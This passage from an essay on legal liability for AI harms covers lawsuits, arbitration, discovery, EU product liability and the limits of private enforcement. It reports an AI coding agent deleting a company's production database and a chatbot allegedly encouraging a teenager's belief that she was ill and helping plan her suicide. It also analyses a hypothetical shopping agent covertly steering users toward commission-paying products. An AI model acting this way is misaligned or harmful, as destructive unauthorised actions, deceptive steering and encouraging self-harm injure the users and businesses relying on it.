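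PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the deletion took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that his post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered the data. At the time, people who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but there was no such delay when software sent the same command directly. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says both routes now have the 48-hour delay.

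Crane knew what he had lost and which tools were involved, and he could describe the incident publicly the next day. Even so, a lawsuit might not have recovered much. Once the data was restored, the main loss was 30 hours of disrupted business. Because that loss was purely financial, PocketOS would probably have to claim it under its contracts, and software contracts commonly limit what the supplier has to pay.

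The shopper with the $60 kettle has nothing similar to post about, and could have an excellent legal claim without ever knowing it.

### From an injury to a provable claim

Even serious injuries can come to light by chance. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for a 13-year-old girl allege that Google's Gemini chatbot spent months encouraging her belief that she was severely ill and helped her plan her suicide. Her parents didn't know that she could use Gemini on her school laptop. The school's monitoring software flagged a document she had written and alerted a counsellor who had left nine months earlier but was still on the alert list. The counsellor warned the parents, who intervened in time. Google's products raised no alert, according to the complaint as described in Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026).

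Users also need a record of their conversations. Moffatt's screenshot was enough because the whole case was about one answer. Emma's lawyers allege that Google gives ordinary account holders full transcripts of their conversations but withholds them for student accounts. Their complaint therefore relies on the school's records of what she typed, and includes Gemini's replies only where she copied or repeated them. Companies must keep relevant records once they can foresee a lawsuit, but by then they may have deleted some under their normal policies. A user who suspects harm should save the conversation and ask the company in writing to preserve its logs.

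Users who obtain records must still prove what caused the harm. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the boy had misused ChatGPT. Rerunning the same prompts can't settle the cause, because the model may give a different answer.

For steering, the ordinary standard of proof creates an additional problem. Suppose an honest agent would leave out the cheaper kettle in 5% of sessions, and the steering agent leaves it out in 6%. Of every 60,000 users who don't see the cheaper kettle, 50,000 would have missed it anyway. The chance that steering caused any one user's loss is

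(6 − 5) ÷ 6 ≈ 17%

A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so none of the 60,000 could win on this evidence, even though 10,000 of them lost money because of the steering. An individual could win on statistics alone only if steering more than doubled the rate, to above 10%. A regulator seeking a penalty for the practice usually doesn't have to identify the 10,000.

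The user also has to choose whom to sue. PocketOS could have blamed the developer of the model, the maker of the coding agent or the hosting company, and each could have pointed to PocketOS's own handling of the access token. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises a law firm's view that contracts dividing responsibility between these companies do not bind consumers. A shopper will usually do best to sue the deployer first, because it made the promises and took the payment. The developer is the better defendant if the fault is in the model's design.

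A supplier can also be the right defendant. In Mobley, the judge accepted that Workday could be directly liable under California law as the employers' legal agent, meaning someone who acts for another. If other courts follow her, users could sue the company that built a harmful feature without suing each business that switched it on.

### Classes of users who saw different things

A class action spreads the cost of proof over many users, but a federal class seeking damages must show that its common questions outweigh the individual ones. This is harder to show for a personalised agent, whose users each gave different instructions and saw different products, than for a bank that charged everyone the same unlawful fee.

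The 2025 ruling for Mobley suggests a way around this. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that applicants with different qualifications could still share the question of whether Workday's system disadvantaged people over 40, and the answer would be the same for all of them. A class of shoppers could similarly ask whether the agent used their purchase histories to decide who saw the cheaper kettle.

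But this was a preliminary ruling under a lenient standard, and its main effect was to let Mobley notify other applicants. Workday now argues that the case involves three features, which two companies built and each employer configured separately. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. An operator that changes its model every few months could make similar arguments about a class of shoppers.

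Even a class that wins on the common question can have trouble dividing the damages. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that every member of a federal class needs a concrete injury to recover damages. In the kettle example, five out of six users who missed the cheaper product would have missed it anyway. If nobody can tell which users those are, a court may refuse to certify a damages class.

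Asking only for an injunction avoids much of this. A class that does so must mainly show that one order can correct how the defendant treated its members. On 1 December 2026, parents from eight states filed a class action to make Google remove Gemini from its education products. They seek no damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents in Eight States Sue Google in Texas Federal Court* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) says the suit covers millions of people.

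Google had already made a partial concession. In early November, the week Emma's lawyers announced her case, it said it would turn Gemini off by default in school student accounts, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026). Schools that want students to use Google Search must still accept its AI summaries, but an injunction could remove that condition.

### Arbitration clauses and mass arbitration

Many users can't bring a class action because the terms of service they accepted require them to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law generally protects these clauses even where a state would consider the ban on class actions unfair. Few people will go through arbitration alone to recover a loss as small as $4. Regulators can still go to court because they did not agree to the terms.

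Arbitration clauses do not always keep users out of court. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to order arbitration in a class action over automatic renewals of SuperGrok, xAI's paid chatbot service, because the sign-up page did not make the terms conspicuous enough. Minors can often withdraw from contracts, and a dead user's parents may never have accepted the terms. In the EU, courts can strike down clauses that force consumers into arbitration.

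Lawyers have also used arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them. In mass arbitration, they file thousands of individual claims at once, and the company has to pay a fee for each. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in initial fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause for customers in 2021 after receiving more than 75,000 claims.

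At DoorDash's rate of $1,900 a case, 10,000 users with $4 claims would cost the steering operator $19 million in fees, over six times what it earned from the practice. The claims would be worth only $40,000 in total. The fees give users with small claims leverage, but the resulting pressure to settle has little to do with whether the claims have merit.

Companies have responded by rewriting their terms. OpenAI's 2025 US terms grouped similar claims into batches of up to 50. If each batch incurred a single $1,900 fee, the 10,000 claims would cost $380,000, and the steering would still be profitable. A large arbitration provider has also replaced some early per-case fees with a flat charge. Arbitration is usually private, so other users may never learn what the operator did.

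### What discovery can reveal

Discovery can give a plaintiff much of the evidence that outside testers lack. The shopper's lawyers could demand the operator's instructions to the agent, its commission contracts and the results of any experiments it ran on users. They could also question engineers under oath. If an audit had shown that two groups of users see different kettles, an internal message might show that someone intended the difference.

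A copyright case shows how much data plaintiffs may be able to obtain. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give news publishers and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. No external audit has had access to anything comparable. Similar records from a shopping agent, along with users' purchase histories, would let a plaintiff detect differences as small as those a regulator could detect.

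Users would have difficulty reaching discovery. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that a federal complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and that facts merely consistent with a violation are not enough. This rule spares companies from having to open their files to anyone with a suspicion. But if a user's only evidence were a receipt for a $60 kettle, a court would dismiss the case before discovery, because the receipt is consistent with honest advice from the agent.

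The judge dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024 but let most of an amended one proceed that July. Workday's website helped his case by describing software that could automatically advance or reject applicants. A shopper would need similar evidence to avoid dismissal, such as an employee's account or an audit showing a large difference between users. Discovery is therefore most useful for explaining a pattern that someone else has already found.

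Discovery also can't produce data that nobody collected. Workday says that the records its opponents obtained contain no ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyse age, the subject of the largest claim. The process can burden the plaintiff too. In the Raine case, OpenAI reportedly asked for a list of the people who attended the boy's memorial service. Some families will drop a good claim to avoid such requests.

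### Settlements and secrecy orders

Lawyers often can't share the evidence they obtain, because judges routinely approve protective orders that forbid them to disclose documents the company has marked as confidential. There are good reasons for these orders, since 20 million conversations contain private matters and a company's code may be valuable. But they can also stop a plaintiff's lawyer from warning other users or passing evidence to a regulator. The public usually sees the documents only if someone files them in court and the judge refuses to seal them, or if the case goes to trial.

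Most cases end before trial. Garcia's case seemed likely to produce important evidence after a federal judge in Florida let most of it proceed in May 2025 and treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design. In January 2026, she and families in three other states agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on undisclosed terms. Other chatbot companies can't tell what the settlement cost, so they can learn little from it about the sanction they would face for similar conduct.

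A secret settlement can suit both sides, because the company will pay the plaintiff extra for silence. Class settlements are more open, since a judge must approve them and class members must receive notice. Settlements with public authorities are usually public too. The FTC normally publishes its complaint and the order, so other companies can see what it objected to and what it obtained. Courts could limit the secrecy of private settlements by letting plaintiffs share evidence of continuing danger with regulators, even if a protective order would otherwise forbid it.

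### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European claimants have no general equivalent of US discovery, but the revised Product Liability Directive will give some of them a limited form of it. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update to an older agent could bring it under the new ones.

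Under the directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a phone or through the cloud. The developer of an AI system, or a company that sells someone else's system under its own name, is therefore liable for damage from a defect even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to learn after release. Information is not a product, however, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is a defect in the software or just bad information.

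A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

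The presumptions also help claimants prove causation. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes a causal link. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court can then presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A family in Emma's position would benefit from them because medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage.

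Most of the other harms in this section fall outside the directive.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| An agent destroys a family's photos | Yes, if they suffer a financial loss |
| An agent deletes a company's database | No, because only individuals can claim, and not for data they use professionally |
| Moffatt's fare or the $15 kettle overcharge | No, because the loss is purely financial |
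| Discrimination in hiring | No |

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill part of this gap. It would have helped people suing under national fault-based laws, which can cover a wider range of harms, by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption of causation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of discrimination and financial loss now depend on national law and more specific EU rules, which for steering again means the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

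### Chatbot laws that let individuals sue

US states have started to let private parties sue under their AI laws, beginning with laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for handling talk of suicide. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

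Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Plaintiffs must prove an injury even to recover the fixed sum. But the published procedure is easy to check from outside, so a lawyer can discover one kind of violation before filing anything.

Emma's case includes one of the early claims under this law. Google may argue that Gemini in a search engine is not a companion chatbot, since the law excludes systems that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. A shopping agent would probably be excluded too. Even if it weren't, the law does not forbid it to favour products whose sellers pay a commission.

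Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that also let individuals sue, starting in January 2027. Oregon's law, like California's, provides damages of $1,000 per violation. Washington's is enforced through the state's consumer protection act, which requires private plaintiffs to show an injury to their business or property. A teenager's psychological harm may not qualify, but a parent's payment for the subscription might. New York's earlier law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day even if no injured user has come forward.

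## Abusive litigation and the rules meant to prevent it

Fixed damages like the $1,000 in California's chatbot law give injured users a reason to sue over small harms. They also give lawyers a reason to look for companies that will settle to avoid the cost of defending a suit. A lawsuit is abusive when the plaintiff profits mainly from the defendant's cost of responding, regardless of any harm the defendant did. Even a single baseless claim can be abusive. Filing many suits isn't abusive in itself, because a lawyer who sues 500 companies that all broke the same law may be doing what the legislature wanted.

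### Why a company pays to end a weak claim

Suppose an honest shopping agent has 10,000 subscribers who each pay $100 a year. One subscriber sues on behalf of them all, alleging that the agent steered them, and asks for $1 million in refunds. The claim has a 1% chance of success. A trial would cost the plaintiff's side $150,000 and the operator $100,000. The plaintiff's lawyer offers to drop the case for $20,000.

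A 1% chance of $1 million is worth $10,000, so the plaintiff would never spend $150,000 on a trial. But the operator can't just wait for the plaintiff to give up, because if it ignores the complaint, the court may award the plaintiff everything by default. Defending itself could cost the operator up to $100,000, and in the US even a winning defendant normally pays its own lawyers, so settling for $20,000 is cheaper. A claim filed to get such a settlement is called a nuisance suit.

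Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, show that such a plaintiff can get at most the defendant's cost of defence, or the whole sum at stake if that is smaller. In their example, filing costs $25, defence costs $200 and the plaintiff has a 1% chance of winning $1,000. The defendant accepts a demand for $180 even though it knows that fighting would make the plaintiff give up.

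Whether a plaintiff can extract a settlement depends on who has to spend money first. Rasmusen (1998) points out that high defence costs alone are not enough. If the plaintiff had to commit to a trial before the operator spent anything, the operator could refuse to pay and wait for the plaintiff to drop the case. Real lawsuits fall between that case and one in which the operator has to spend its whole defence budget first. An early motion to dismiss might cost the operator $25,000, and the plaintiff could still drop the case afterwards. This may be why demands are often closer to $20,000 than to $100,000. A company that expects many such claims may also fight the first few to discourage the rest.

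The $20,000 would go to one subscriber and a lawyer, and the other 9,999 subscribers would get nothing. If the agent had been steering them, it could continue to do so. A settlement that ends only the named plaintiff's claim doesn't need a federal judge's approval.

Fixed damages make the same weak claim far more valuable. If a statute awarded $5,000 per user, the claim would be for $50 million, and a 1% chance of winning would be worth $500,000. The plaintiff would then be willing to go to trial, so the operator would pay up to $600,000 to settle, the sum of its expected loss and its defence costs.

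Under a one-way fee award, a winning plaintiff recovers legal fees from the defendant, but a losing plaintiff doesn't have to pay the defendant's fees. If the plaintiff's fees are $150,000, this adds only $1,500 to the operator's expected loss on a claim with a 1% chance of winning. It adds much more when the claim is strong, even if the violation is trivial. Suppose the operator left a required notice off its website and the plaintiff has a 95% chance of winning. Defending the case would cost the operator an expected $242,500, which is $100,000 for its own defense plus 95% of the plaintiff's fees, even if the law provided no damages.

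Nuisance value also helps some people with good claims. Rosenberg and Shavell describe a plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 who would have to spend $250 on litigation. The plaintiff would lose money on average by going to trial, but the defendant will still pay up to $200 to avoid the cost of a defence. A rule that removed all nuisance value would leave this plaintiff with nothing. The users who lost $4 each to steering are in a similar position.

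### Laws that produced waves of suits

In Germany, someone who sends a justified warning letter can usually make the recipient pay the lawyer's fee. Collecting these fees had partly become a business model by 2013, according to a government statement published by the German parliament. The government estimated that about 10% of warning letters in 2017 were abusive. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Bekämpfung des Abmahnmissbrauchs* (2019), a bill from the right-wing opposition party AfD, quotes this estimate but adds that no reliable figures exist. According to the bill, the problem is mainly in online retail, where some senders set up "fake shops" that hardly traded and then searched for rivals that had left out consumer information.

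The bill also notes that abusive letters are usually legally correct. The senders want fees and contractual penalties, so they avoid claims they might lose in court. Ottofülling (2021) found abuse in well under 1% of the judgments examined. This doesn't contradict the government's estimate, because most letters never reach a judge and abusive senders have a particular reason to avoid one. Ottofülling also works for the Wettbewerbszentrale, which sends many letters itself.

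Some California cases were more obviously exploitative. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the general public without having lost anything. Trevor Law Group, a Beverly Hills firm, used a front organisation to sue roughly 2,000 small businesses, mainly repair garages and restaurants. It found many of them through public lists of minor regulatory violations and asked each for a few thousand dollars. The state's attorney general sued the firm under the same law, and its lawyers gave up their licences in 2003.

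California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Private enforcers can sue for penalties of up to $2,500 a day per violation, keep a quarter of the penalty, and recover their legal fees. In the late 2010s businesses paid roughly $25 million to $35 million a year in private settlements, and about three quarters of that money went to lawyers. That share suggests that fees drive many of the cases, although the payments don't measure the product changes that settlements can also require.

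In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without written consent. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The state's highest court held in 2019 that plaintiffs needn't show any harm beyond the violation itself, and in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. An employee who scans four times a day to clock in and out makes about 1,000 scans a year, so at $5,000 each, one employee's claim could reach $5 million a year, the upper figure in Foley & Lardner's *BIPA Alert Seventh Circuit Ruling Applies BIPA Amendments Retroactively* (2026). Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies, counted 57 suits in 2017 and 427 in 2024, according to Legal Newsline.

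Website-accessibility suits show that legal fees alone can sustain a large volume of litigation. The Americans with Disabilities Act lets private plaintiffs win an injunction and legal fees but not damages, though California and New York law can add some. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw counted 814 federal suits over inaccessible websites in 2017 and 3,255 in 2022. A few firms filed many of them, often with nearly identical complaints.

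### Valid claims and better compliance

Identical complaints may describe identical violations. WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, tests the home pages of a million popular websites every year with automated software. In 2019, it detected accessibility failures on 97.8% of them. Not every failure breaks the law, but a lawyer who picks websites at random will find real barriers for blind users on many of them.

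A high volume of cases is also normal in a country that relies on private enforcement. The Wettbewerbszentrale handled 3,000 to 4,000 warning procedures a year and took several hundred cases to court, according to its *Abmahnmissbrauch* (2019). An environmental group pursued tens of thousands of violations. Many of the car dealers and manufacturers it warned over missing fuel-consumption information thought that pursuing so many must be abusive, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected that argument in a dealer's case in 2019.

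The German bar association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) argues in *Es gibt keinen Handlungsbedarf im Abmahnwesen* (2019) that politicians make strict consumer rules and then dismiss violations as trivial. It says companies that pay to comply are right to resent rivals that don't. The association represents lawyers who earn money from warning letters, but it has a point, since the legislature can drop a notice requirement if violations are too trivial to enforce against.

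Changes in company conduct would be better evidence for private enforcement. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute, which studies chemicals and health, and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 32 manufacturers and retailers about Proposition 65. More than three quarters said it had led them to reformulate products. Companies that agree to interviews may be unusually conscientious, though, and some of the effect may come from the warnings the law requires rather than from lawsuits. In Illinois, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its photo-tagging software, and in November 2021 it said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited regulatory uncertainty, so the lawsuit was probably one reason among several.

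Websites improved very little between 2019 and 2025, even though plaintiffs filed more than 15,000 federal suits. The share of home pages with detectable failures fell by only three percentage points, to 94.8%. Each company faces a small risk of a suit and can often settle cheaply, so p and S may both be too low to meet the deterrence condition.

### Wiretapping claims over chatbots

Plaintiffs already bring the same kind of litigation over AI under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which the state passed in 1967 to stop telephone eavesdropping. The act generally forbids a third party to read or record a private communication in transit unless everyone involved consents, and it lets plaintiffs recover $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. A store often gets the chat window on its website from an outside supplier, whose servers receive what customers type. Plaintiffs argue that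 the supplier is eavesdropping and the store is helping it. A person can look for such a window, type a question and have the basis of a claim within minutes.

Judges have disagreed about whether the supplier is a third party or a tool of the store, like a tape recorder. Some ask whether the supplier could use the messages for its own purposes. In February 2025 Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, let a claim proceed over Google's AI software for customer-service calls because Google allegedly could use the calls to train its models.

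The law can produce large demands over a harmless practice when a company's supplier only stores messages. But it also addresses suppliers training their models on private conversations, which many customers would object to and couldn't see. The California Senate voted unanimously in June 2025 to exempt commercial business purposes from much of the law, but the Assembly did not pass the bill that year. A broad exemption could have ended many weak claims, and perhaps also claims like Saje Lim's over the tracking code on ChatGPT's website.

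### Lawsuits that AI helps to write

AI tools can lower the cost of bringing any kind of claim. In federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners, the share with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for almost two decades and then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that the number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs and was concentrated in simpler types of case, such as civil rights and consumer credit. An AI detector flagged 1% of sampled complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026.

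These cases also make more work for courts. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing more than two and a half times as many filings and orders per court in their first six months as they did before AI spread, and they did not end any sooner. Defendants also have to respond to many of those filings.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) tracked the outcomes of complaints whose style suggested AI use. They contained more legal citations than other recent complaints by self-represented plaintiffs but did not win more often. Courts dismissed 61.1% of those that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others. The plaintiffs were also more likely to be suing for the first time in the sample, which suggests that the complaints did not come mainly from a few serial litigants. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said it was still "very, very, very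 rare" for a self-represented litigant to win.

Neither study can prove that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that household debt and reduced federal enforcement could explain much of it. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, so more people may have had to sue for themselves. But household finances worsened gradually, whereas the share of self-represented cases was flat until 2023 and then rose steeply in nearly every state. AI probably explains a substantial part of the rise, and reduced federal enforcement probably contributed in 2025. The Georgetown paper also objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden, and notes that their results had improved slightly.

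The exact share of AI-written complaints is less certain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. After recalibrating their methods using filings with invented citations, which AI had almost certainly written, the researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined. The finding also applies to San Francisco and excludes debt-collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

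Australia's Federal Court reported a similar rise in proceedings by self-represented people, from 477 to 861 in a year, though EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the rise to AI. US judges have warned or sanctioned plaintiffs in over a dozen employment cases for AI-written briefs with false or misstated citations. But some pleadings have improved, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*.

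In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, a nuisance suit is profitable when filing costs less than defending. AI makes filing cheaper, so more weak claims become profitable. It could also make defending cheaper, which would reduce what companies pay to settle. For now the effect on AI operators is probably modest, because federal courts generally don't let people without lawyers represent a class. A self-represented user could claim $5,000 under the wiretapping law but couldn't seek $50 million on behalf of 10,000 users.

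None of this makes hidden steering easier to find, or gives a shopper the facts that a complaint needs.

### Restricting who can sue

In November 2004, California voters passed Proposition 64, which ended the practice Trevor Law Group had used by requiring private UCL plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The rule stopped front organisations from suing businesses they had never dealt with, but it is hard to say how far the total number of UCL suits fell because reliable counts from before 2004 are scarce. The rule also affected plaintiffs with no connection to such schemes. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied it to pending cases, including a disability group's suit over department-store aisles allegedly too narrow for wheelchairs.

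A shopper who learned about steering could probably meet the requirement. The court held in 2011 that buyers can sue if a false label led them to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have, even if the product works. The requirement is harder to meet for the people most likely to discover steering. A consumer group that only compares test accounts hasn't lost money on a purchase, so it would have to find an affected customer or rely on diverted staff time, as LASST does.

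Germany's 2020 reform relied more on approving plaintiffs and reducing what they could earn. The federal government's draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung des fairen Wettbewerbs* (2019), proposed narrower standing, smaller financial rewards and easier counterclaims. To sue under the final law, a business association must register with a federal office and have at least 75 member companies, and a competitor must do a significant amount of business. A competitor can no longer recover its lawyer's fee for warning a rival about missing information on a website, and it can't demand a penalty clause from a small company for a first violation of this kind.

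The reform aimed to halve the number of abusive letters. VGSD's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung des fairen Wettbewerbs* (2019), a joint statement from an association of self-employed people, called this unambitious because it accepted the other half. The justice ministry (BMJ) commissioned a study on whether the reform had succeeded. BMJ's *Evaluierung der Regelungen zur Verhinderung des Abmahnmissbrauchs* (2022) says that legislators had only limited data when they wrote the rules. Without a reliable figure for abusive letters before the reform, any estimate of the reduction is uncertain.

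Rätze (2020) criticised the restrictions on who can sue and the new formal requirements for letters in *Gesetz zur Stärkung des (un)fairen Wettbewerbs*. The AfD's bill had objected to a minimum membership because some industries contain only a few companies. This could be a problem for AI agents. If ten companies offered shopping agents and three of them took no commissions, those three could not form an association with 75 members. A company whose new agent has few customers might also fail the test that competitors must meet to sue, even though it has the skill and incentive to test its rivals.

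### Limiting what a suit is worth

The best evidence on capped damages comes from Illinois, which changed its biometric law in August 2024 so that repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation (Inside Privacy, *Illinois Enacts BIPA Amendment Limiting Violation Accrual*). New class actions fell about 65%, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, and settlements fell from $206 million to $136.6 million (Legal Newsline, 2026). Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) also shows a large decrease in a separate count, though lawyers told the publication that other factors had contributed. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the cap to cases already pending when it passed (Inside Privacy, *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*).

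The cap seems to have reduced the number of suits without ending them. According to Duane Morris, plaintiffs' lawyers turned to other statutes that might pay more, so some of the litigation moved. The number of suits also can't show whether companies now collect fingerprints lawfully or just get sued less often when they don't.

A cap would most discourage AI agent cases that affect few users and cost a lot to prove. Suppose an agent steers 200 of its 10,000 users, and the law allows $1,000 for each. A lawyer paid a quarter of the award would get $50,000. If an audit needed 150,000 sessions to find the steering, as in the earlier example of a rare fault, it would cost $150,000 even at $1 a session, so no firm would look for it. A higher cap for conduct that the operator concealed would keep some of these cases worth bringing while still limiting claims over a missing notice.

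Making the loser pay both sides' costs is the usual remedy for weak claims, and in Rosenberg and Shavell's model it eliminates nuisance suits completely. The honest operator could refuse the $20,000 demand, defend itself and recover its $100,000. But the rule doesn't stop abusive claims that are legally correct, and in the same model it makes people more willing to bring claims that are likely to succeed. This is why Germany, which already had the rule when warning letters became a business, removed fee recovery for minor online violations.

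Loser-pays also discourages plaintiffs who can't see the evidence before they sue. Suppose an outside audit suggests steering, and the plaintiff estimates a 30% chance of winning $550,000, for an expected award of $165,000. Under the US rule, the plaintiff's side risks only its own $150,000 in costs and might go ahead. Under loser-pays, it has a 70% chance of paying both sides' costs of $250,000. That is an expected cost of $175,000, so it would not sue, even though the operator's records might have shown that the claim was true.

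Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting a defendant bar settlement, so that a plaintiff who wasn't prepared to go to trial would give up. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, replied that this would also stop good claims. For example, it would stop the plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300, because that claim has value only as a settlement.

### Notice periods and government screening

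Proposition 65 requires enforcers to send the company and public prosecutors a notice 60 days before suing. An enforcer who claims that a warning was missing must also give the attorney general the facts behind the claim, including an expert's opinion. The attorney general can tell an enforcer that a claim has no merit and can object to settlements in court. Notice and review may have improved the claims, but the number of notices still rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2015 to more than 4,000 in 2023. Since 2013, businesses have also been able to end claims over a few types of violation, such as missing signs about alcohol, by fixing the problem within 14 days and paying $500.

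A cure period, which gives the operator a chance to fix a violation after being notified of it, suits violations that anyone can see, such as a missing sign. The sign goes up, the public benefits, and the lawyer earns little. For hidden steering, a cure period would be close to an amnesty, because the operator could stop when notified and keep the $3 million. A legislature that wants a cure period could limit it to missing notices and disclosures, and require the operator to preserve its logs from the day it is notified.

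Government screening depends on whether the authority has the staff and the will to screen suits. The Justice Department almost never used its power to dismiss weak whistleblower suits. A stricter rule would require an agency's permission before anyone could sue. This would block nuisance suits, but also any valid claim that the agency had no time to study or preferred to avoid. If the volunteers who exposed Instacart's price tests had needed the FTC's approval to sue, they might have had to wait for the agency to investigate a practice it had not yet noticed.

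### Proposals to limit private AI suits

The simplest way to prevent abusive private suits is not to allow private suits, as several states have chosen in their AI laws. Texas's 2025 AI act, for example, leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives companies 60 days to correct a violation. Supporters of this approach argue that public officials can ignore harmless violations and apply one interpretation across an industry, and that it spares small developers from demands they can't afford to fight.

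Texas has had a biometric privacy law similar to the one in Illinois since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general brought the first case in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. Private plaintiffs in Illinois had sued Facebook over the same technology in 2015 and settled for less than half as much. The Texas approach also avoided hundreds of suits against employers over time clocks. But it produced no cases for 13 years, and by the time Texas sued, Facebook had already announced that it was shutting the system down.

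In Congress, the main dispute is over pre-emption, which means replacing state law with federal law. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would suspend certain state AI laws for three years. The 269-page draft would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

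The draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports, so its effect on private suits would depend on which laws that phrase covers. The UCL and the laws against hacking and wiretapping do not target AI, so most of the suits against AI companies so far could probably continue. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI system is easier to challenge, because a developer could argue that it targets development. That argument could delay a case for years even if it eventually failed.

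A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws, create a federal duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If injured people could sue for a breach of that duty, they might gain more than they lost, since a single federal standard would spare them from fitting new harms into old state statutes. If only an agency could enforce the duty, they would lose state claims without gaining a federal one.

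Companies reasonably complain that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, and that private plaintiffs can turn each difference between them into a lawsuit. But when only a federal agency can enforce a rule, enforcement depends on the agency's budget and leadership. Derek Mobley's claim against Workday survived a change in federal policy because he didn't need the government's help to pursue it.

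By contrast, some Democrats want to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, and a House Democrat published a draft that would do so in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. This would help a family that already has a transcript or a company that knows which agent deleted its files, but it would do very little for a shopper who doesn't know about the $45 kettle.
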